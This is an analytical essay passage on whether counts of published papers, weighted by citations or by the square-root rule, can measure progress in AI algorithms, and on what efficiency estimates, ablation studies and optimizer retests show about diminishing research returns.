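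Citations are an obvious way to give important papers more weight, because a few papers receive very many of them. SPIRES, a database of high-energy physics, classed papers with at least 500 citations as "renowned", and only 44 of about 24,000 qualified, according to *Copied citations create renowned papers?*. Important papers also tend to come from a small group of people. *Newton hypothesis*, an essay on the blog Nintil, cites a study by Ioannidis and colleagues of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. The 1% who published every year accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

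### Three weighted counts and one example

Let N be the number of papers that a field publishes in a year, and c the number of citations that a paper receives within a fixed period, such as five years from publication. A modeller could then calculate any of these series:

- Fixed threshold: the number of papers with c of at least K, where K is the same for every year.
- Top 1%: the number of papers whose c is among the highest 1% for their field and year.
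- Adjusted total: the sum of c for all papers, after dividing each paper's c by the average for its field and year.

Suppose that a field grows from 10,000 to 20,000 papers a year and the average reference list grows from 30 to 45 entries, only because researchers split their studies into smaller papers and cite one another more. The number of new ideas stays the same, but the total number of citations rises from 300,000 to 900,000 a year. If each year's papers receive as many citations as they make, the average paper receives 30 citations at first and 45 later.

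Suppose the fixed threshold is 300 citations, and that 100 of the original 10,000 papers reach it while 225 reach 200. If longer reference lists raise every paper's citations by half, papers that would have reached 200 now reach 300, and the share that meets the threshold rises from 1% to 2.25%. With 20,000 papers, that share is 450 papers. The count has risen 4.5-fold, by a factor of 2 because there are more papers and 2.25 because reference lists are longer.

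When the number of papers rises from 10,000 to 20,000, the number in the top 1% by citations rises from 100 to 200. Apart from ties, this count is always 1% of the total, so it grows exactly as fast as the number of papers.

The adjusted total also rises from 10,000 to 20,000, however often the papers are cited. The citations of all N papers add up to N times the average, so dividing by the average leaves N, the number of papers.

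| Series | Early year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas | unchanged | unchanged | none |
| Papers | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2-fold |
| Unadjusted citations | 300,000 | 900,000 | 3-fold |
| Papers with at least 300 citations | 100 | 450 | 4.5-fold |
| Papers in the top 1% | 100 | 200 | 2-fold |
| Adjusted total | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2-fold |

If these changes took ten years, ideas would appear to grow by 15% a year under the fixed threshold and by 7% under both the top-1% count and the adjusted total, although their true growth rate is zero.

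The obvious corrections don't work. Raising the threshold from 300 to 450, in line with the average, reduces the later count to 200, the same as the top-1% count. Dividing citations by the field's total for each year gives 1 in both years. That is correct in this example, but the result would also be 1 in both years if the number of ideas had grown tenfold.

Now suppose the field still publishes 10,000 papers a year, but each is twice as useful and receives twice as many citations. The top-1% count stays at 100 and the adjusted total at 10,000, so neither reflects the improvement. The number of papers above a fixed citation threshold would rise, but it would also rise if reference lists got longer.

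### Citation inflation and the wait for citations

Reference lists have grown much longer. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) use the term "citation inflation" for the growth in citations caused by more papers with longer reference lists. The total number of citations made by papers in Web of Science rises by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. *Nature* shows the effect of longer lists alone, because it has published a roughly constant number of papers a year for six decades. Its average article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

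A fixed citation threshold becomes easier to reach over time. Petersen and colleagues report that the median-cited paper received 2 citations within five years in the 1980s and 9 in the 2000s. *The Memory of Science* (2016) also finds that the share of papers with no citations has fallen dramatically.

The two sources of inflation may be linked. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) attributes the growth of reference lists largely to growth in the number of articles available to cite. If so, reference lists in a fast-growing field like machine learning should lengthen even if authors are no more inclined to cite than before.

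*The Memory of Science* recommends discounting citations by year so that researchers of different generations can be compared fairly. This is sensible for careers, where the question is how a person did relative to their contemporaries. But for a whole field, a discount that removes all growth in citations also removes any growth that came from better ideas.

Citations also take time to arrive. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986), Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield write that references to a publication generally peak two to five years after it appears. With a five-year window, the papers of 2021 can't all be assessed until the end of 2026, so the series would not yet cover papers written after ChatGPT came out. A two-year window is more current but penalises work that others are slow to take up. References to Price's own book, for example, kept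 rising for a dozen years. Counting all citations to date is worse than either, because older papers have had longer to collect them and the latest years will always seem to show a decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used citations to study whether new papers displace the work they build on. The disruption index they used is (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k), where N_i is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1, and they reported that it had declined over time for both papers and patents. But a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, and such records are concentrated in the early years. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to these records, because it disappears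 for papers and shrinks for patents once their effect is removed. In a random sample of the records, the original documents did contain references for 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents. Longer reference lists also push the index towards zero, because they increase N_k. After controlling for such problems, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the decline and lists other studies that found one, including an analysis of audio recordings of forró, a Brazilian style of music, which can't be affected by missing references. But the forró analysis is hardly evidence about science, and the trend in the index is too uncertain to use for correcting paper counts.

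### What earns a paper its citations

Even without inflation, citations are closer to a measure of a paper's usefulness to other authors than to a measure of technical progress or the quality of an idea. A machine learning team may cite one paper for a training method it used, another for a dataset it ran tests on, a third for a rival method it beat, and a survey for background. Each paper gains one citation, but only the first contributed a method to the team's work. A highly cited method may never improve a leading system, and engineers who use a method inside a company without publishing don't add to its citations.

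Trajtenberg's result for CT scanner patents is some evidence that citations reflect value. But it covers a single technology, and patent examiners and inventors cite for different reasons than people who write conference papers.

Part of the inequality in citations could also be luck. *Copied citations create renowned papers?* describes a model in which all papers are equally good, but authors often copy citations from other papers' reference lists. A paper with a few early citations is then more likely to gain others. The model predicts about 40 renowned papers among the 24,000 in SPIRES, close to the actual 44. This shows that a very unequal distribution of citations is not in itself evidence of a very unequal distribution of ideas. It doesn't prove that the papers were equally good, since a model with differences in quality might fit just as well.

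Authors cite their own work, and Petersen and colleagues note that self-citation is more prominent in larger teams. If five coauthors each cite their joint paper once in later work with other people, it has five citations even if no one else cites it. That is more than half of what the median-cited paper of the 2000s received in five years. Some of the growth in citations in computer science may therefore come from larger teams.

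A paper can also gain citations because its topic becomes fashionable and attracts more authors. Price (1965) found in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* that the fraction of new papers citing a given paper halves in about ten years. The literature doubled in the same time, so the paper's yearly citations stayed almost constant. The number of papers at leading AI conferences has been doubling about every three years. If the fraction citing each paper fell at the rate Price found, its yearly citations would rise by about 60% every three years. Machine learning papers probably go out of date faster than that, which would make the rise smaller.

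Comparing each paper only with others on the same topic would reduce the effect of fashion, but it can hide influence. If a paper starts a new topic, it may be the only one on that topic in its year. Its citations then equal the topic's average, so its adjusted score is 1, however many researchers build on it.

These problems are smaller when the papers come from one field and one year. The papers have had the same time to collect citations, and researchers in the field have the same citing habits, so a large difference in citations is reasonable evidence that some papers influenced other researchers more. If a laboratory wrote 3% of a year's machine learning papers but 12% of the most cited 1%, we can conclude that its papers were unusually influential. We can also track its share of the most cited 1% over several years to see whether its relative influence rose or fell. Surveys should still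 be compared with other surveys, and benchmark papers with other benchmark papers.

The same data can't show whether the field as a whole produced more ideas than it did ten years earlier. If the number of top papers doubles from 100 to 200 because the field published twice as many papers, the laboratory's count rises from 12 to 24 even though its share stays at 12%. Adjusted scores also can't show whether computer vision is advancing faster than robotics, because the average score in each field is set to 1.

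### The square-root proposal

An older proposal estimates the number of important results from the number of papers, without using citations. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, examines the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's claim that the volume of really important production is the square root of total production. Rescher credited the idea to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, but Furner finds no basis for that attribution in *The Social Contract*, where Rousseau uses the square root only as an illustration and warns against taking it literally.

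Modellers would apply the rule to growth, since few people would expect 10,000 papers to contain exactly 100 important results. If the number of papers quadruples, the number of important results doubles. In steady growth, important results grow at half the rate of papers. Papers at leading AI conferences increased tenfold between 2014 and 2024, which would mean only about a 3.2-fold increase in important results, or growth of 11.5% a year instead of 23%. If paper counts track research effort, the rule corresponds to λ = 0.5 and β = 0 in the law of motion.

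Price made a similar claim about scientists. According to a 1963 review of his book *Little Science, Big Science* in The New York Review of Books, he claimed that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists. He also thought that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Together, these claims mean that doubling the number of good scientists requires four times as many scientists and sixteen times as much money.

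Price (1965) starts from the fact that most authors publish very little. He writes that if you take the square root of the total number of authors, that many authors typically write about half of the literature. Out of a million publishing scientists, 1,000 would write half of the papers. Since prolific authors also tend to do more important work, he guesses that these 1,000 would produce 70–80% of the important content.

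*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) notes that this can be derived from Lotka's law, which says that the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². The derivation only works if a few authors are impossibly productive:

1. The number of authors with at least n papers is roughly the total number of authors divided by n. A million authors therefore include about 1,000 with at least 1,000 papers each.
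2. Authors with n papers contribute n × 1/n² = 1/n of the literature, up to a constant. Adding this up, authors with 1 to 1,000 papers contribute as much as those with 1,000 to 1,000,000.
3. The top 1,000 authors thus write half of the literature, but only if the most productive of them writes about a million papers.

If nobody writes more than 1,000 papers, half of the literature comes from people who have each written about 32 or more, and there are some 30,000 of them rather than 1,000. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out an exact version of Price's law and found no empirical support for it as a model of how many papers authors publish.

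Counting productive people is also different from counting important results. Suppose Price is right and the number of scientists quadruples from one million to four million, with papers per scientist unchanged. The group that writes half of the literature then doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 people, but its output quadruples because the total number of papers does. Important results would grow as the square root of the number of scientists only if each member of this group contributed a fixed number of them, however many papers the group wrote.

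The historical evidence is mixed. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, studied nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. In the early phases of both disciplines, first-rate work seemed to grow as the square root of the number of papers. A logarithm fitted better afterwards, which implies even slower growth. If papers increase exponentially, first-rate work then increases only linearly. But mathematics showed constant or increasing returns when output was measured by the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms.

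Newer studies also find that knowledge grows more slowly than the square root of the number of papers. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) measures knowledge as the reduction of uncertainty in a citation network, and finds that it grew linearly while the networks grew exponentially. Changes in citing habits could affect this measure. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) counts distinct concepts in the titles of physics, astronomy and biomedicine papers, so it doesn't rely on citations. The number of papers grew 100- to 1,000-fold, so the square-root rule predicts a 10- to 32-fold increase in important results. The range of concepts, an imperfect guide to those results, grew only a few-fold. It also didn't shrink when physics publications fell to a fifth of their previous level during the Second World War, though the rule predicts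 a fall of more than half.

Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the number of scientists able to contribute to progress rises in proportion to the number who enter science. They followed new assistant professors in US physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The share whose work received at least one citation in their first three years stayed roughly constant. Because hiring fell as well as rose, a general upward trend can't explain the result. But one citation is a very low standard for importance, and citation inflation could have kept the share constant even if average quality had fallen.

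Some of this disagreement arises because the studies use different standards for what counts as important. In *Quality Retardation*, Rescher (2006) argues that the higher the standard of quality, the more slowly the number of results that meet it grows. This can be modelled by letting important results grow as N^γ, where N is the number of papers and a lower γ (gamma) represents a higher standard. If the number of papers rises 16-fold, important results rise 8-fold with γ at 0.75 and 4-fold with γ at 0.5. Counting the top 1% of papers amounts to setting γ to 1. A modeller who uses the square root (γ = 0.5) is therefore choosing one of many possible standards, and cannot tell from the paper count which is right for AI.

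Taking the square root of the paper count also fails to correct its faults. In the example where papers doubled and ideas stayed the same, the estimated number of important results would still rise by 41%.

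## How publication volume relates to gains in AI capability

Even a well-weighted paper count doesn't measure whether AI systems got better. Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power, more or better data, or better algorithms, such as a new network design. Companies get more computing power by buying chips, and they pay for much of their data. Published ideas can directly account for only part of the gains from better algorithms, because companies also use methods they keep secret.

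Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much computing, algorithms and data contributed to gains in language models between 2014 and 2023. The computing used to train the models grew about a million-fold. Better algorithms and data, whose effects the study could not separate, had roughly the same effect as a further 22,000-fold increase in computing. On a logarithmic scale, computing accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth. If published ideas supplied half of the rest, they would explain about a fifth of the total.

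A second calculation in the same study attributes even more of the improvement in performance to computing. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5–40%.

### How to estimate algorithmic efficiency

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares measuring it to measuring productivity, which economists estimate as the growth left over after accounting for the inputs they can count. For AI, what is left over is the gain in capability that more training compute doesn't explain.

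The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and find the model that reached it with the least computing in each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and found that the computing needed to match it had fallen 44-fold by 2019. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show that the estimated pace of progress can vary by a factor of about ten depending on whether the chosen level is easy or difficult to reach. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more computing, so later algorithms seem to have added little.

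This method also gives implausible results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244-million-fold in a year.

Ho and colleagues instead fitted a curve to 231 language models at once. They started from a known relationship, or scaling law, between a model's prediction error L, its number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside the network) and the amount of training text D:

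L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and a, b, p and q are constants. They then assumed that algorithmic progress makes each parameter and each piece of text more effective every year, as if N were growing at an extra rate n and D at an extra rate d. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic progress increases "effective compute" at the rate n + d, doubling it every 0.69/(n + d) years.

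The preferred estimate is that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The 22,000-fold total comes from extending the rate over nine years. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

The fitted curve treats all developers in a given year as equally good at designing algorithms, but companies with the largest datasets probably also have the best methods, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) gives a first-pass estimate that this overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting for it would lengthen a doubling time of 8.4 months to more than six years.

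More recent estimates are mostly higher but no more precise. Anson Ho collected them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, along with a revised interval for his own 2024 study. His sources include Aaron Scher; Whitfill, Snodin and Becker; and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which supplies two of the estimates.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
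|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, pairs of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's current guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Some of the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, the last two are 80% intervals based on judgement, and the one for pairs of models is the spread of the individual results. Ho's current guess covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, while his 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first and longest stage.

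Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three well-known estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year, two concern the cost of training a model and one concerns the cost of running it. A method can reduce one cost without changing the other.

### How much of the gain is better data

Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress comes from better data. If so, the number of papers about algorithms is largely unrelated to that progress. However, Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

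For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest training budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much computing, compared with only 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

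There are also few changes in the recipes. Patel and Han list improved optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training), new ways of encoding word order, different normalization and about half a dozen others. By comparison, the five leading conferences published more than 12,000 papers in 2024. But the list covers only changes used in a handful of open models, and each item may rest on several papers.

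Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold improvement. When Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is much slower than the other estimates, probably in part because their models were small. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text. Data's share of the gain may therefore be lower for the systems people actually use.

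Data progress overlaps with published research, since papers describe many of the methods for filtering web pages. Other data improvements are less visible in papers. Developers spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments for their models. They also train small models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Most estimates leave out the computation used for the larger model, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency.

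### How concentrated the gains are

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablation experiments, in which they trained small transformers with old and new versions of each component and recorded how much computing each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes saved less than half of the computing.

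The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the standard design for language before 2017) with the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold. The total was still less than 100-fold after adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into units) and "mixture of experts" designs (which use only part of the network at a time).

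One study looked for the remaining gains in changes that become more valuable as models grow. It trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and measured how fast the error fell with more computing. Apart from an irreducible part, the error was proportional to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, where C is the computing used. To match a transformer's error, an LSTM therefore needs computing proportional to the transformer's computing raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

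A transformer without the newer components had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as a modern one's. The many refinements published after 2017 therefore seem to give a fairly constant saving, while the transformer's advantage over LSTMs keeps growing.

The other change that depends on scale concerns how to divide computing between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Extending all the trends to the computing levels of 2023 gives this breakdown:

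| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the logarithmic gain, and the second corrected a recommendation in an earlier paper. The paper with the wrong recommendation, the paper that corrected it and the paper that introduced the transformer each add one to a paper count.

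Measured gains can also arrive years after the idea behind them was published. If developers keep adding computing to transformers, measured efficiency relative to LSTMs will keep rising even if nobody publishes another idea. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers and so doesn't improve relative to them. A modeller who compares paper counts with the LSTM-based figure would credit the papers of 2023 with gains that came from the transformer, introduced in 2017, and a larger computing budget.

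Researchers disagree about how far to trust these numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes the experiments as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large models, which would make the usual way of measuring progress wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes only that such changes are weak evidence against forecasting progress from past rates. Ho finds the argument plausible but objects to the size of the extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments used a tiny fraction of the computing used by those in the table. He also points out that AI has recently improved without much growth in training computing, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

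The total is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the estimate from 3,360-fold to 485-fold in one direction or 35,860-fold in the other, even if the curves still match the measured error at the low end. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and little time on large LSTMs. Ho and colleagues had earlier credited the transformer with a gain of only 7.2-fold, about 20% of the total, although their method assumed that its advantage hardly varied with scale.

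These choices affect the size of the total gain more than how concentrated it is. The same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Retesting published improvements

If a few changes produced most of the progress, many papers that reported improvements must have added little. Several teams have checked this by testing published methods under the same conditions.

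Narang, Chung and colleagues (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021) implemented more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in the same software. They trained each version with the same settings and roughly the same size or amount of computing, then tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Most changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were small adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that software.

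A poor reimplementation could make a good idea look useless, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They compared 19 modified versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the original on 12 benchmarks. Six versions scored noticeably higher, six noticeably lower, and seven showed no clear difference. With so many comparisons, some will look good by chance, and only two improvements remained after a standard correction for this. One failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%.

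Comparing optimizers at the same settings isn't necessarily fair, however. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that even closely related optimizers can need very different settings, so a new method tested with the old method's settings may do worse than it could. They therefore tuned each of eleven optimizers, including the standard one, AdamW, separately for models of several sizes.

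Papers that introduced new optimizers typically claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When AdamW was well tuned, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The claimed speedups were 2 times for Muon and 1.4 times for Soap, but both were about 1.3 times as fast as the tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

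Much of the claimed speed came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline. Several of the papers used a common AdamW recipe that Wen and colleagues could make up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. An optimizer that only matched a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have looked twice as fast as AdamW.

The retests don't always agree. Semenov and colleagues, who compared optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues, ranked Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that Semenov's team processed less text in each training step, which suits some optimizers better than others.

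These results are hard to reconcile with treating papers as equal units of output. In the law of motion, each idea raises the technology by a constant percentage, and these gains compound. Ten separate improvements of 10% would make training 2.6 times as efficient. But developers normally choose one optimizer for a given set of parameters, so ten rival optimizers that are each 10% better than AdamW improve training by only about 10%.

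None of these studies measures the share of all machine learning papers that contribute to progress. Zhao and colleagues chose their methods by hand, and most papers don't propose a new transformer component or optimizer. Tests on small models can also miss useful changes. One combination of two changes made no detectable difference at 1.2 billion parameters but performed best at 3 billion.

### The cost of searching for good ideas

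A low success rate doesn't mean the unsuccessful papers were a waste. If nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, researchers have to try many of them. Suppose developers adopt a method from one paper in 500. To avoid the work on the other 499, somebody would have had to know in advance which one would succeed.

Judging ideas early is especially difficult in AI because a method's value can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that a very useful change may look modest in a small experiment. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Academic papers mostly report small experiments, which can suggest promising methods, but companies have to run the expensive tests needed to choose between them. Companies rarely publish those tests, so paper counts leave out this part of the search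 for better methods.

Papers can also help improve AI capability without introducing a successful method. A student who spends a year on an optimizer that fails may learn enough to build a better one later. Narang and colleagues proposed no new design, but readers of their results can avoid testing dozens of existing ones.

Other papers contribute something that efficiency measures leave out. Patel and Han argue that the main value of recent work on model design was to make more computing usable. Training larger models can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. A method that solves one of these problems may save no computing on a small model but be necessary to train a large one. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which makes training faster without reducing the number of calculations. When researchers divide capability gains between computing and algorithms,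 they count some of the benefit of such papers under computing.

The argument that unsuccessful papers are a necessary part of the search for better methods has limits, though. People can use it to excuse any number of such papers, and a failed project helps others only if they learn that it failed. A paper that reports a twofold gain from a badly tuned comparison can lead other researchers to pursue the same dead end. Wen and colleagues had to run a large study to find out how well ten optimizers actually worked.

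If each paper is one attempt to find a useful idea, the number of papers measures research effort. It measures output only if the success rate stays constant, and that rate falls if ideas get harder to find.

### What a correlation between papers and progress can show

Estimates of algorithmic progress come from data on models and don't include the number of papers. Estimated progress and the number of papers have both risen for years, so they would correlate strongly even if papers had no effect on progress.

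Suppose that capability depends only on computing and rises by one point each time computing doubles. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used for training doubled about every six months, so capability would rise by about two points a year. If the number of papers grew by a steady 23% a year, its logarithm would also rise in a straight line and would correlate perfectly with capability.

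If papers and computing both grow at steady rates, the data contain almost no years in which one grew without the other, so adjusting for computing doesn't separate their effects. Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the effects of algorithms and computing, because developers tended to introduce new methods and larger models together.

Comparing year-to-year changes removes the shared trend and tests whether efficiency rose faster than usual when the number of papers did. But Ho and colleagues warn that their method can't measure progress reliably over such short periods. If the true correlation between yearly changes in papers and in efficiency were 0.8, but four-fifths of the variation in the measured efficiency changes were error, the expected correlation would be 0.8 × √0.2, or about 0.36. With nine yearly changes, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically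 significant at the 5% level. A weak correlation would therefore be little evidence about whether papers matter.

Delays weaken the correlation further. The transformer paper appeared in 2017, and much of its benefit came later, when developers could afford larger models.

In the strictest version of the output view, every paper adds the same percentage to efficiency. A longer comparison is a better test of this version. If the number of papers grew by 23% a year from 2012 to 2023, progress should have been about 3.5 times as fast from 2018 onwards as before. Ho and colleagues compared the two periods and found only a slight increase. Their test is too imprecise to rule out a moderate acceleration, but it shows no sign of a 3.5-fold one. Even if efficiency gains have since risen from 3× to 10× a year, the continuously compounded rate has only about doubled.

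If ideas are getting harder to find, we would expect the number of papers to grow while the rate of progress stays roughly steady, so this pattern doesn't count against papers as a measure of effort.

Gains in capability also lead to more papers. The transformer's success attracted many people, who proposed many modifications to it within about three years. Some of the components that Narang and colleagues tested were older than the transformer, but others came from papers written to change it. Most of the changes didn't improve it. A modeller would see a large gain in capability together with a surge of papers, but the gain came first. Commercial success can have the same effect on a larger scale, since it pays for more computing and attracts students and companies to the field.

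Timing can help show whether papers drive progress or mainly follow it. Growth in papers should come before unusually large gains if papers drive progress, and after them if papers mainly follow it. But researchers also move into a topic when they expect it to advance, so growth in papers can come before gains without causing them.

More convincing evidence would come from a change in the number of researchers that was unrelated to AI progress, such as one caused by a visa rule or a university hiring freeze that affected some topics more than others. If progress then slowed in the topics that lost researchers, while computing and data stayed the same, the lost research would be the likely cause. This would still test the effect of researchers rather than papers, because a hiring freeze reduces both the research done and the number of people who write it up.

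## How the choice changes estimates of diminishing returns

Erdil and colleagues used author counts to estimate r, the returns to research effort, for four software fields. They measured the technology using published estimates of how quickly each field's programs had become more efficient. They measured effort by counting unique authors of papers on each field in OpenAlex, which tags papers by topic. For computer vision, they counted only papers tagged with both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

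### Estimates from one data point per field

Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress in each field, its average rate over the whole period, which is too little to fit λ and β in the usual way. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. They gave λ and β the same starting range, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. This implies a 90% interval for r from 0.03 to 37.5. They then added random shocks to the law of motion and gave more weight to the values of λ and β that best predicted the observed progress from growth in the number of authors.

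| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | r from dividing growth rates | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

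In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and efficiency here means needing fewer trials. SAT solvers search for variable values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints.

One data point narrowed the range for r greatly, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. That field also has the roughest measure of progress, a two-year doubling time based on Moore's law and a study's remark that algorithms had improved SAT solving at least as much as hardware had. For computer vision, the 25th percentile of r is 1.24, so under the model the chance that r is above 1 is more than three in four.

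The separate estimates of λ and β remain imprecise. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Erdil and colleagues call the results tentative because they couldn't tell from a single observation whether the model fits and had no principled way to choose between different sets of authors.

### Falling research productivity with r above 1

An r above 1 is consistent with Besiroglu's earlier finding that research productivity in machine learning was falling by 4–26% a year. Research productivity falls whenever β is positive, but r is still above 1 as long as β is smaller than λ.

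Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.45, so β is 1/1.45, or 0.69. Every time the technology doubles, the same amount of effort produces a growth rate 62% as high as before (2^(−0.69) = 0.62). A field of human researchers would then need 61% more people to keep the same growth rate, and its measured research productivity would fall steadily.

If AI systems do all the research and their effort rises in proportion to the technology, doubling the technology also doubles effort, and the growth rate becomes 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 times what it was. Ideas have become harder to find, but the increase in effort more than compensates.

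A fall in research productivity therefore doesn't determine r on its own. If the technology improves steadily, research productivity falls as fast as effort grows. If effort grows 30% a year, r is 0.67 for a technology that improves 20% a year and 2 for one that improves 60%. Besiroglu's dissertation also measured progress by benchmark results rather than by efficiency, so its figures don't convert directly into the values of r in the table.

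### Computer vision with papers instead of authors

Counting papers instead of authors makes little difference to the estimate of diminishing returns for computer vision. The following calculation is illustrative because it combines the estimate from Erdil and colleagues with trends that Li and colleagues measured for computer science as a whole. All growth rates are continuously compounded.

1. Efficiency that doubles every nine months grows at 0.693/0.75, or 92.4% a year.
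2. An r of 1.45 then implies that the number of authors grew at 92.4/1.45, or 63.7% a year.
3. Fractional papers per author fell by 1.2% a year, so the number of papers would have grown at 62.5%.
4. Whole-count papers per author rose by 3.3% a year, so author appearances would have grown at 67.0%.

Dividing 92.4 by the last two growth rates gives an r of 1.48 for papers and 1.38 for author appearances. The trends for AI alone would give 1.47 and 1.36. These differences are much smaller than the width of the 90% interval, which runs from 0.82 to 2.42.

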